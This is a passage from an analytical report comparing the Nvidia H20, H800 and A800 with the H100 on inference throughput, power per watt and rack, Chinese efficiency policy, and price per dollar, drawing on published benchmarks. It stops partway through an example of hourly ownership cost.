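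Ant Group, which uses H20s at very large scale, tested the 96-gigabyte version. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens per second per eight-chip server, with 4,096-token prompts.

| Chip | New input tokens per second, per server | Output tokens per second, per server | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 32,200 | 14,800 | Average over a day of real traffic |
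| H100 | 50,300 | 22,300 | Benchmark |
| H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 | Benchmark |

The H20's conversion factors are its speeds divided by those of the other chips. The last column is for a request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,536-token answer, the lengths in Ant Group's decode test. Such a request uses 0.52 seconds of server time on an H20 server, 0.15 seconds on an H100 server and 0.23 seconds on an H800 server.

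| H20 compared with | Prefill | Decode | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (benchmark) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| H800 (real traffic) | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The comparison with the H100 is better because both figures come from benchmarks. DeepSeek's H800 servers handled changing demand and mixed prompts, which lowers their average speed and overstates the H20's relative speed. Caching can cause a larger error in the other direction. Dividing the H20's 16,500 by DeepSeek's headline figure of 73,700, which includes cached tokens, gives a prefill factor of 0.22, less than half the result for new tokens.

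The latency targets don't match either. Ant Group's 5,700 tokens per second comes from a service that gives each user about 15 tokens per second, slower than DeepSeek's 20 to 22. At 21 per user, an H20 server produces 5,400 tokens per second, which lowers the decode factor against the H800 from 0.39 to 0.36. The H100 test used shorter prompts than the H20 test, so its chips had less cache to process for each output token, which somewhat inflates the H100's decode speed relative to the H20's. Ant Group's servers also had half the network capacity of the H800 servers that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison (four 400-gigabit links instead of eight), so some of the H20's decode deficit may come from the server rather than the chip.

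Even so, the benchmark figures are much closer together than the theoretical limits. An H20 is worth between 0.26 and 0.33 H100-equivalents for any mixture of prompts and answers, so about 0.3 is a reasonable central value for serving a model like DeepSeek-R1. A model with a different attention mechanism could give a much higher value, as the roofline analysis of Qwen3 suggested.

The prefill factor of 0.33 is more than twice the ratio of peak speeds because the H20 uses more of its arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token (2 × 37 billion), ignoring attention:

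- H20: 16,500 ÷ 8 × 74 billion = 153 trillion operations per second, or 52% of its 8-bit peak
- H100: 50,302 ÷ 8 × 74 billion = 465 trillion operations per second, or 24% of its 8-bit peak

As in Moonshot's prefill measurements, the faster chip probably spent a larger share of its time waiting.

The same figures give a less reliable factor for the H800. Dividing its output by the H100's gives 0.66, which is probably too low because it compares a day of real traffic with a benchmark. *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang* reports that, with the load on the experts perfectly balanced, the H100s' prefill speed came within 5.6% of a profile DeepSeek had published of its own H800 system. The H800 should therefore count as about one H100 in prefill. Its decode factor is less certain, because sending tokens between experts puts more pressure on the H800's slower links.

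### One H20 at different speeds

Ant Group sells inference at three speeds. Comparing them isolates the effect of the latency target, because the chip, model and basic layout stay the same. The last column is each chip's output divided by its number of requests.

| Longest time allowed per token | Requests per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
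| 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |

An H20 produces 41% less output at the fastest service than at the slowest. If an analyst compared the 423 figure for the H20 with a maximum-throughput figure for the H100, the decode factor would fall from 0.26 to 0.15 only because the two figures were measured at different service speeds.

A service's settings also need to suit its batch size. Zhang and colleagues set speculative decoding to guess more tokens ahead. With one request per chip, output rose from 43 to 52 tokens per second, because the H20 had idle arithmetic units to check the extra guesses. With 32 requests, the chip had no idle units, and output fell from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

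### Newer measurements on H20s

The most detailed newer figures come from *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, which LMSYS published with engineers from Ant Group in August 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. The engineers used ordinary 96-gigabyte H20s for prefill and the 141-gigabyte version for decode, because the KV cache needs the extra memory there.

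Successive changes to the software more than doubled decode speed on the same 32 chips. The table gives output tokens per second per chip.

| Software | 4,000-token prompts, 32 requests per chip | Million-token prompts, as many requests as the test fitted |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 320 | 27 (1 request) |
| Improved speculative decoding | 515 | 29 (1 request) |
| New method of guessing tokens | 592 | 39 (1 request) |
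| 4-bit expert weights and a more compact cache | 703 | 177 (4 requests) |

The gain was 2.2-fold for short prompts and 6.6-fold for very long ones, where smaller weights and a smaller cache let each chip serve four requests instead of one. Storing the weights in 4 bits affects accuracy only slightly, if at all. The final version correctly answered 95.5% of school-level mathematics problems in a test, just above the engineers' 95% threshold, but the test is easy for such a model.

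An H20's value in H100-equivalents would have more than doubled over these four steps if the H100's software had not improved. But many of the same improvements also help an H100, so dividing an H20 result from August 2026 by an H100 result from May 2025 would overstate the H20's value.

LMSYS compares the H20 with a B300 instead. Serving a single request, eight 141-gigabyte H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second, compared with 383.7 reported for B300s. The H20 was therefore 0.71 times as fast, although the B300 has about 46 times its peak arithmetic speed (counting the B300's 4-bit mode) and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The speed ratio is higher than the bandwidth ratio of 0.60, probably because fixed delays take up part of the time on both chips. The B300 figure also comes from a different test, with its own software. A single-user test measures response speed, but it is a poor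 guide to how much traffic a fleet can carry.

At a busier setting, the H20s produced 4,670 output tokens per second per server, with each user getting about 36 tokens per second. During prefill, they processed 8,450 input tokens per second per server, and four servers together took 43.7 seconds to process a million-token prompt. These figures show what H20s could do in 2026, but there is no matching H100 test from which to calculate a conversion factor.

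### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, would be the obvious place to look for that test. SemiAnalysis runs popular open models on real chips with widely used serving software, and repeats tests when the set-up changes. It publishes the instructions and logs, so anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests. It plots tokens per second per chip against speed per user, so readers can compare two chips at the same speed per user. It also reports cost and energy per token.

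SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists the A100, H100, H200 and newer chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none of the capped chips. The H100's results may be a fair substitute for the H800's when a model needs little communication between chips. The H20 has no good substitute. Its 141-gigabyte version has the same memory size and bandwidth as the H200, but only 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed.

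InferenceX began with single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. Since August 2026 it has also included AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. AgentX replaces the original text but keeps the prompt lengths, the pauses while tools run and the amount of text each request shares with earlier ones. In the DeepSeek-V4 runs, half the prompts exceeded 88,000 tokens, and the median answer was 413 tokens. Ant Group tested R1 on a different workload, so dividing its H20 figures by an AgentX result for the H100 would not give a meaningful comparison of the two chips.

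InferenceX's usual measure of speed per user starts at the first token of the answer, so it leaves out the wait for prefill, where the H20 is weakest. In the 2026 H20 tests, with 128,000-token prompts and 16 requests per chip, each user received about 32 tokens per second once the answer began, so 413 tokens took 12.7 seconds. With none of the prompt in the server's cache, prefill took another 8 seconds on two servers, which lowers the effective speed to 20 tokens per second. InferenceX also offers an end-to-end measure that includes this wait. The two measures would be much closer if most of the prompt were cached.

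Speed per chip also depends on which chips are counted. When separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode, Patel and colleagues divide output tokens by the decode chips alone. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) objects that this makes such systems look 1.4 to 2.5 times as productive as they would if every chip were counted. Ant Group's figure of 5,700 also leaves out the prefill hardware. Its system has as many prefill servers as decode servers, so counting both would roughly halve the output per server. The H200's figure of 982 tokens per second includes both input and output tokens, and only about a ninth of them are output.

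### How software changes the rankings

Software changes alone can alter how chips rank on InferenceX. Until 21 August 2026, AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM, another open-source serving program, on end-to-end performance per dollar with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead, according to Quilici and colleagues. The B200 was already ahead when it ran SGLang, so the tie partly reflected the choice of program.

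New models tend to show the largest gains, because developers haven't yet tuned the software for them. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that, at 40 tokens per second per user, GB300s running DeepSeek-V4 produced 2.1 times as many tokens in June as at the model's release. With speculative decoding and 80 tokens per second per user, they produced 2.6 times as many.

doubleAI, which sells code optimisation, had its AI system rewrite the serving software for a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on four B200s. It reports three times vLLM's peak throughput and higher speeds than any comparable GB300 result on InferenceX. This is a company advertising its product, and the GB300 would presumably also benefit from such tuning. But the result shows how much performance standard software can leave unused, even on a popular chip.

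Chinese operators also have a strong reason to tune their services for the H20. Ant Group has spent years on engineering for the chip, which most American companies never used. H20 results from well-tuned services probably overstate what a smaller Chinese company gets from its chips.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

No benchmark covers every chip, so comparing them all on the same terms requires a model. Epoch AI released such a model, the Inference Performance Index, on 9 November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

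The index reportedly rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s for agentic inference, ten times the 2.5 H100s it is worth on 8-bit arithmetic. That is plausible because InferenceX measured ratios of up to 65 between the same two chips in FP8. The GB300 has more and faster memory than the H100, and its 72-chip rack lets far more chips share a model over fast links.

Measuring these extra features would probably also raise the H20's rating above its arithmetic factor of 0.15, and lower the H800's below 1.00 on models that span several chips. If the 25-fold rating is right, both capped chips would look weaker against a GB300 than they do on arithmetic alone.

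Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. It found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average unit of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier, because newer chips made up more of the total. A stock of H20s and H800s can gain only from better software. Comparing China's stock with the world's in ordinary H100-equivalents may therefore understate how far China has fallen behind in its capacity to run agents.

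### Models against measurements

Epoch AI's earlier work shows how a model of this kind can use benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from May, estimates how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could generate. It starts from the roofline model, then allows for chunked prefill and speculative decoding. To account for losses that the theory ignores, it adjusts three numbers until the predictions fit 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips:

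- the chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed;
- they achieve 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, which also covers time spent moving data between chips;
- each step of decode takes an extra 5 milliseconds.

These corrections cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. They would also improve the H20's standing in decode. If chips lose a larger share of their memory bandwidth than of their arithmetic throughput, bandwidth remains the H20's limit up to a batch of about 80 requests, instead of 37.

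The DeepSeek-R1 measurements show that using the same percentages for every chip works poorly for chips as different as the H20 and H100. At 65% of peak arithmetic throughput, eight H20s should process about 20,800 input tokens per second, 26% more than Ant Group measured. Eight H100s should process about 139,000, nearly three times what LMSYS measured. Assuming equal efficiency would therefore give the H20 a prefill factor of 0.15 instead of 0.33. Some of the H100's shortfall is due to early-2025 software, so the right factor today could be lower than 0.33.

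The workload matters as much as the corrections. In Epoch AI's model, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the world's Blackwell output from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. A single index number depends on an assumed mix of short and long requests, and chips with different strengths will change rank as that mix changes. An analyst can see this in a model by changing the assumption, while a benchmark covers only the cases someone has run.

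Benchmarks are still better evidence than a model for how a particular chip performs on a particular job. For the H20, an analyst can combine the two by fitting the model's efficiency to Ant Group's measurements, instead of borrowing it from newer chips, and then using the model to vary prompt length, caching and speed per user. The same approach would work for the H800 if DeepSeek or another large operator published a full-load test with its latency target. It is most needed for Chinese-made chips, because their software differs more from Nvidia's than the H20's does.

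## Equivalence per watt and per rack

A data centre can run out of electricity or space before its owner runs out of chips. The useful comparison is then how much work a chip does per watt of power or per rack of servers. The per-watt factor follows from the per-chip one:

per-watt factor = per-chip factor × (power per H100 ÷ power per chip)

A chip's H100-equivalence per watt depends on where the analyst measures power. The chip's own rating leaves out the server's processors, memory, network cards and fans, as well as the building's cooling. This extra power is about the same for a weak chip as for a strong one, so including it lowers the H20's equivalence per watt, because the H20 needs more servers to do the same arithmetic.

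### At the chip

Nvidia's datasheet rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. The H20's rating is less certain. Analysts usually cite 400 watts, but Dell (2025) lists it at 500 watts in the guide to its XE9680 server. 神州云科 (2025), a Beijing server company, also gives 500 watts, but its machine appears to be a rebranded XE9680, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Dell also lists the A100 at 500 watts instead of the usual 400, so the higher H20 figure could reflect a version of the chip with a raised power limit. 500 watts is the safer assumption for planning a site because it describes a server that customers could buy.

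| Chip | Rated power | 8-bit arithmetic per watt (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 700 W | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 400 W | 0.26 | 2.09 |
| H20 | 500 W | 0.21 | 1.67 |
| A800 | 400 W | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| H200 | 700 W | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The H20's arithmetic speed is 85% lower than the H100's, but its rated power is only 29% lower, or 43% if the lower rating is right. The H20 is therefore inefficient per watt at training and prefill, but it looks very efficient at decode when memory bandwidth is the limit.

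Ratings are maximums, and real chips often draw less. *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a power curve to measurements of H100s generating text for between 1 and 256 requests at a time. An H100 draws about 300 watts when idle and 600 under load, so a lightly loaded chip wastes a lot of power. The H20's advantage in decode is less certain than it appears in the table, because an H100 limited by memory bandwidth may draw well below 700 watts. But an H20 reads memory 1.19 times as fast, so it still does more decode per watt unless it draws more than 1.19 times the H100's power. Even at its full 500 watts, it would do more decode per watt whenever the H100 drew more than 419.

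### In the server

Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives the maximum power of a DGX H100, its eight-chip server, as 10.2 kilowatts. The eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts. The other 4.6 come to 575 watts per chip, so each H100 needs 1,275 watts in total. If an H20 server also needs 4.6 kilowatts for everything besides the chips, each H20 needs 1,075 watts in total at a chip rating of 500 watts, or 975 at 400.

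That is an assumption, but Dell's guide gives it some support. The XE9680 takes H100s, H200s or H20s in the same case, with the same choice of processors, the same sixteen fans and the same six power supplies. The guide also allows a rough check on the 575 watts:

- Two processors at up to 350 watts each add 88 watts per AI chip.
- An ordinary network card for each chip adds up to 75 watts.
- The power supplies lose 4–6% of what passes through them, or about 60 watts per chip.

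These add up to about 220 watts, not counting the memory, drives, NVLink switches and fans. Five of the 2,800-watt supplies can run the whole server, and they could deliver up to 1,050 watts per chip on top of an H100's 700, though a manufacturer would normally leave a margin. The assumed 575 watts is between 220 and 1,050, but it is probably a little high for an H20 server, whose fans have less heat to remove.

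### In the building

Data centre operators measure overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.30 means cooling and electrical losses add 30% to the equipment's power. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that estimates the energy use of AI services, assumes 1.30 for H800s in China and 1.20 for H100s when an operator hasn't disclosed its own figure.

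PUE cancels out if both chips are in the same building. Otherwise it changes the comparison, so an H800 in a typical Chinese facility counts as 0.92 H100s per watt (1.20 ÷ 1.30) even though the two chips have the same rating. The table shows the capped chips' results at all three levels, with those for a 400-watt H20 in brackets.

| Where the power is measured | H800, arithmetic | H20, arithmetic | H20, memory bandwidth |
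|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.00 | 0.21 (0.26) | 1.67 (2.09) |
| Server | 1.00 | 0.18 (0.20) | 1.42 (1.56) |
| Building, at the two default PUEs | 0.92 | 0.16 (0.18) | 1.31 (1.44) |

When power is measured for the whole building, the H20's factor for arithmetic per watt falls almost to its per-chip factor of 0.15, so its low power rating hardly helps with training.

These bandwidth figures are upper limits for decode. In DeepSeek-R1 benchmarks, the H20 is equivalent to about 0.3 H100s. It delivers 0.42 times the H100's performance per watt of chip power and 0.36 times its performance per watt of server power.

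### Power for a matching cluster

Matching the peak arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s takes about 13,700 H20s. At the H20's 400-watt rating, the chips alone would draw 3.8 times as much power as the H800s. Including the rest of the server raises the ratio to 5.1, and also using the 500-watt rating raises it to 5.6. The next table shows how much the ratio depends on the server overhead.

| Other server power, per chip | H20s at 400 W | H20s at 500 W |
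|---|---|---|
| None (chip ratings only) | 3.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 220 W | 4.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 575 W | 5.1 times | 5.6 times |
| 1,050 W | 5.5 times | 5.9 times |

The power ratio can't exceed 6.7, the ratio of chip counts, however large the overhead is. A reasonable estimate is roughly five to six times the power.

With 575 watts of overhead per chip, the H800 servers need 2.6 megawatts and the H20 servers need 14.7 megawatts. A PUE of 1.30 raises these figures to 3.4 and 19.1 megawatts. At equal utilisation, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 54 days on either cluster and use up to 4.4 gigawatt-hours on the H800s or 25 gigawatt-hours on the H20s.

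### Racks, ports and cables

Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* describes four DGX H100s per rack as typical. At that density, 256 H800 servers fill 64 racks, while 1,713 H20 servers fill about 430.

An H20 server uses 8.6 kilowatts and a DGX H100 uses 10.2, so a rack can sometimes hold more H20 servers. The saving is small and matters only when it leaves enough power for a whole extra server. The 41-kilowatt limit below is enough power for four DGX H100s, and the other two limits are illustrative.

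| Power limit per rack | H800 servers per rack | H20 servers per rack | H800 racks | H20 racks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 1 | 2 | 256 | 857 | 3.3 |
| 41 kW | 4 | 4 | 64 | 429 | 6.7 |
| 52 kW | 5 | 6 | 52 | 286 | 5.5 |

The H20 does best in the 20-kilowatt rack because two H800 servers exceed the limit by 0.4 kilowatts. An older hall with limited power and cooling could therefore suit H20s better than the average figures imply, but the cluster would still take up more than three times as much floor space.

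Denser servers show the same effect. Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* describes a design with four chips per tray. An enclosure holds four trays if the chips run at 700 watts, five at 600 and six at 500. It could therefore hold 24 chips rated at 500 watts instead of 16 rated at 700. If those 24 were H20s, they would have 22% of the arithmetic throughput of 16 H100s, compared with 15% for equal numbers of chips.

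The network grows faster than the power. Supermicro's *GPU A+ Server AS -8125GS-TNHR*, an H100 and H200 server, has one network card per chip, the usual arrangement for training. At that ratio, the H800 cluster needs 2,048 ports and the H20 cluster needs 13,700. DeepSeek connected its servers through eight parallel networks, each with two layers of 64-port switches. The same design at full bandwidth takes 96 switches for 256 servers and about 650 for 1,713 servers. Each port needs one cable to the first layer and another from there to the second layer, so the cable count rises from about 4,100 to 27,400.

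The owner could install fewer network links, because each H20 does far less arithmetic and so has less data to exchange per second. Ant Group's H20 servers have four links instead of eight. At that number, the 1,713 servers would need about 6,850 ports, 3.3 times as many as the H800 cluster. Each H20 would still have over three times as much network bandwidth per operation as an H800.

### The scale-up domain

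A scale-up domain is the group of chips that share the fastest links. For the H100, H800 and H20, it is the eight chips in one server. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks extend NVLink to 72 chips, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Data leaving the domain travels over the ordinary network, at 50 to 100 gigabytes per second per chip according to Patel and colleagues.

The size of the domain matters most for large mixture-of-experts models. With DeepSeek-R1 on eight chips, each chip holds 32 of the 256 experts in every layer. Across 64 chips, each holds four, which leaves more memory for KV caches and allows larger batches. Each chip also reads fewer weights per step. At a large batch size, each reads about 21 billion if 32 chips share one copy of the model, compared with about 84 billion if the same chips form four separate groups of eight. But spreading the experts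 out means sending tokens between all the chips at every expert layer, which works much better over NVLink.

The best evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who measured almost three times as many tokens per chip from the GB200 as from the B200 at 60 tokens per second per user. Both use the same Blackwell silicon, and the GB200's peak 8-bit speed is only about 11% higher, so most of the gain must come from the 72-chip rack and its software. *The 1/W Law* lists the GB200 at 1,200 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so the GB200 produces almost 2.5 times as many tokens per watt of rated chip power. On GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller model, the GB200 produced more than twice as many tokens as the B200 at around 100 tokens per second per user.

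The advantage fades at higher speeds per user because the batches become small enough to fit within one eight-chip server. Patel and colleagues also found that B300s connected by the ordinary network matched GB300s at high speeds, because the small batches don't fill even the slower links. At those speeds, delays in starting each transfer matter more than bandwidth.

This changes how the H20 and H100 compare with a Blackwell rack, but not the H20's value relative to an H100, since both come in eight-chip servers. An owner of H20s or H800s can still spread a model over many servers, as DeepSeek does, but traffic between servers is much slower. With a network link of 50 gigabytes per second per chip, it moves at a ninth of NVLink speed for the H20 and a quarter for the H800, whose NVLink is already slow. The H20 may lose less performance than that ratio suggests, because it produces fewer tokens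 to send.

An H100e total that counts only arithmetic therefore understates how well Blackwell racks serve large models at moderate speeds. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which includes communication between chips, is one attempt to correct this.

A large scale-up domain can also compensate for weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects each of its 384 Ascend 910Cs to all the others. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the system at 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double Nvidia's 72-chip rack, using about five times as many chips, each a third as fast. On peak 16-bit arithmetic, the Huawei system is worth about 303 H100s. H20s have enough NVLink speed for a similar design, but their standard servers don't extend NVLink past eight chips.

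### Agents per megawatt

Some benchmarks now measure power directly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test whose main result is agents per megawatt, the number of AI coding agents a system can serve at once for each megawatt its chips draw. It replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns, averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request. The tester keeps doubling the number of agents until the service becomes too slow, then narrows the search to find the maximum.

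Three standards of service apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The loosest requires 20 tokens per second per agent and the first token within 10 seconds. The strictest requires 180 tokens per second per agent and the first token within 3 seconds. A quarter of requests may fall below the speed target, and 5% may exceed the time limit for the first token.

Blackwell systems served far more agents per megawatt than Hopper ones, and 72-chip racks did better than single servers. The comparison may be unfair to the H200, the only Hopper chip in the first results. Nvidia tuned the B300 and GB300 systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that the chip may have more room for improvement.

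The test would also overstate the H20's efficiency relative to the H100 if anyone submitted one, because it counts only the power of the chip and its memory, leaving out processors, networking and cooling. If an H20 served 0.3 times as many agents as an H100, it would serve 0.42 times as many per megawatt at rated chip power, but only 0.36 times as many if the rest of the server were counted. By contrast, InferenceX reports energy per token on an "all-in provisioned" basis, which includes more of the supporting equipment.

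The limits on waiting time would put the H20 at a disadvantage. In the 2026 tests of the same model, two H20 servers took about 8 seconds to process 128,000 uncached tokens, which would meet the 10-second limit but not the middle standard's 5-second limit. Agents reuse most of their history, so such long waits should be uncommon if the cache works well.

### Whether power matters in China

One view is that China has so much electricity that inefficient chips are a minor problem. Blablová and Rahman name chip manufacturing as China's first bottleneck and software as its second. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* predicts that after 2030 the United States will face power bottlenecks that China won't.

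An estimate of how much computing power China holds shouldn't be reduced just because the H20 is inefficient. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.5 million H20s implies a maximum demand of about 2.1 gigawatts, counting servers and a PUE of 1.30. H100s with the same total arithmetic throughput would need about 0.4 gigawatts. The difference of 1.7 gigawatts is less than 0.1% of China's generating capacity, which exceeds 3,000 gigawatts.

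Even in a country with abundant power, a single site is limited by its grid connection. A 10-megawatt data centre with a PUE of 1.30 can power about 6,000 H800s or 7,200 H20s. The H20s provide about 1,070 H100e in peak arithmetic, less than a fifth of what the H800s provide. To build a large training cluster from H20s, a company needs a much bigger site or several connected sites, and has to pay for a larger network.

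Chinese companies seem to care about efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* reports that the industry complained about the energy costs of domestic chips and that officials responded by proposing subsidies. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports cuts of up to 50% in data centres' power bills and describes Chinese chips as 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20. If those figures are right, the same work would take 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity, so halving the bill would cover the difference. But a subsidy doesn't add capacity at a site that is already full.

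The claim that Huawei's 910C is 30% less efficient than the H20 probably refers to generating text (decode), where the H20's memory bandwidth gives it an advantage. It can't refer to peak arithmetic, because the 910C would then have to draw about 3,600 watts, three times a GB200's rating. The H20 is therefore a poor choice per watt for training but a good one, by Chinese standards, for decode.

### The 2025 efficiency rules

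The strongest sign that power use might restrict the H20's sales in China came in March 2025. The Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new data centres and expansions. *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* (Harici) reported that the H20 did not meet these requirements. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) said that strict enforcement would bar Chinese firms from buying the chip and put Nvidia's $17 billion of revenue in China at risk.

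The requirement was probably a minimum for arithmetic per watt, since the H20 would do well on memory bandwidth per watt. Nvidia could have met an arithmetic minimum by lowering the chip's power, but the export limits left almost no room to raise its arithmetic throughput. TechPowerUp (2025) reported that Nvidia had offered to modify the H20, possibly reducing its performance, and that the rules were apparently not yet strictly enforced.

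The rules seem to have had little effect before other restrictions overtook them. Nvidia was still selling H20s in quantity when the US licence requirement cut off supply in April 2025, and Beijing's reported import ban followed later that year. Beijing also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* reports that this could affect most current projects, because most large data centres have received some government money. It also reports that one planned Nvidia facility in the north-west has been suspended. These measures depend on where a chip comes from, so they would still have applied to a more efficient H20.

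China has kept efficiency as a policy goal. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 432* (2025) reports that the government wants data centres to reach "internationally advanced" levels of work per unit of energy by 2030, and to use 60% of their power capacity. The energy target could still affect installed H20s, depending on how officials define work. An H20 does about a fifth as much arithmetic per watt as an H100, but it can generate more text per watt when memory bandwidth is the limit.

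## Equivalence per dollar

A weak chip can still be a good buy if it is cheap enough. The conversion per dollar has the same form as the one per watt:

per-dollar factor = per-chip factor × (price of an H100 ÷ price of the chip)

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips, so analysts estimate them from news reports and the company's revenue. Epoch AI puts the price of an H20 in 2024 at $10,000 to $15,000 and that of an H100 at $25,000 to $32,000, with midpoints of about $12,200 and $28,200. At the midpoints, an H100 costs 2.3 times as much as an H20, which gives the H20 these factors:

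- arithmetic per dollar: 0.15 × 2.3 = 0.35
- memory bandwidth per dollar: 1.19 × 2.3 = 2.8

The per-dollar ratios vary by almost a factor of two across the price ranges. At the lowest H20 price and the highest H100 price, the H20 provides 0.48 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100 and 3.8 times as much bandwidth. At the highest H20 price and the lowest H100 price, those ratios fall to 0.25 and 2.0. At any prices within these ranges, the H20 provides less arithmetic per dollar than the H100 but more bandwidth.

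Epoch AI also publishes a table of performance per dollar, based on TPP, that lists the H20 at 0.31 in early 2024, relative to an H100 at its lower 2025 price. The same table lists the H100 at 0.89 in early 2024, and dividing 0.31 by 0.89 gives 0.35 again.

The other capped chips were priced more in proportion to their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800, about the same as for the H100, so the H800's per-dollar factor is about 1.00. For the A100 and A800, it uses $10,000 to $15,000. At the midpoint prices of $12,500 for the A800 and $30,700 for the H100 in 2023, the A800 provides 0.79 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100 and 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

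These ratios depend on Nvidia's pricing as well as on its chips. An H20 has a full-sized Hopper die and more memory than an H100, so it probably costs about as much to make. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) note in *InferenceMAX™* that some chip vendors earn gross margins of 75%, meaning they charge four times what the hardware costs them. Nvidia could have made the H20 a much better or worse buy by changing only its price.

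Two Chinese sources can be used to check the price ratio. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* lists cloud rental prices of $2.00 an hour for an H800, $0.80 for an H20 and $0.75 for an A800. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), which describes ByteDance's system for serving mixture-of-experts models, lists relative prices of 5.28 for the H800 and 1.85 for the H20.

| Prices used | H20's price ÷ reference chip's price | Arithmetic per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar |
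|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 (against the H100) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 (against the H100) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Step-3 rents (against the H800) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| MegaScale-Infer (against the H800) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 3.4 |

The H20 looks best in the last two rows, probably because scarcity had raised the H800's price in China. Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 there after October 2023.

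### Servers and networks

A data-centre chip needs a server, and a large cluster also needs a network. Suppose these add $10,000 per chip for both the H100 and the H20. An H100 then costs $38,200 and an H20 $22,200, so the H100 is only 1.7 times as expensive. The H20's per-dollar factors fall to 0.26 for arithmetic and 2.1 for bandwidth.

Both factors fall by a quarter because the shared cost changes only the price ratio, which multiplies every measure. A fixed $10,000 adds 82% to the cost of an H20 but only 35% to that of an H100. A shared cost likewise lowers the per-dollar factors of any other chip cheaper than the H100. As the shared cost grows, the price ratio approaches 1 and the H20's per-dollar factors approach its per-chip factors of 0.15 and 1.19.

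Published server prices suggest that $10,000 per chip is about right for everything besides the chips in a server with a modest network. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate of $270,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, including $195,000 for the chips, which leaves about $9,400 per chip for everything else. IFP cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate of 1.1 million yuan, or about $150,000, for an H20 server in March 2025. Subtracting eight H20s at $11,400 each leaves about $7,400 per chip.

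A full training network costs more. IFP assumes the network costs about a quarter as much as the servers, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that trained frontier models. That would be roughly $9,000 per H100, bringing the total shared cost to about $20,000. At that cost, the H20's factors are 0.22 and 1.8.

The price gap is even smaller for large American buyers, who pay less for H100s. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the biggest cloud companies paid $190,000 for an H100 server by 2025, 27% more than the Chinese estimate for an H20 server. At those prices, an H20 provides 0.19 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 and 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

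### The cost of an hour

Buyers also pay for electricity, space, repairs and the use of their money. Total cost of ownership combines these with the purchase price. For one chip and its share of the cluster:

hourly cost = purchase price × (capital charge + upkeep) ÷ 8,760 + power × (hosting + electricity price × PUE)

The capital charge is the share of the purchase price that the owner must recover each year to repay the full price with interest over the chip's life. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, it is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and power is in kilowatts.

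The example below uses these inputs:

- Epoch AI's 2024 midpoint prices, plus $10,000 per chip for the server and network
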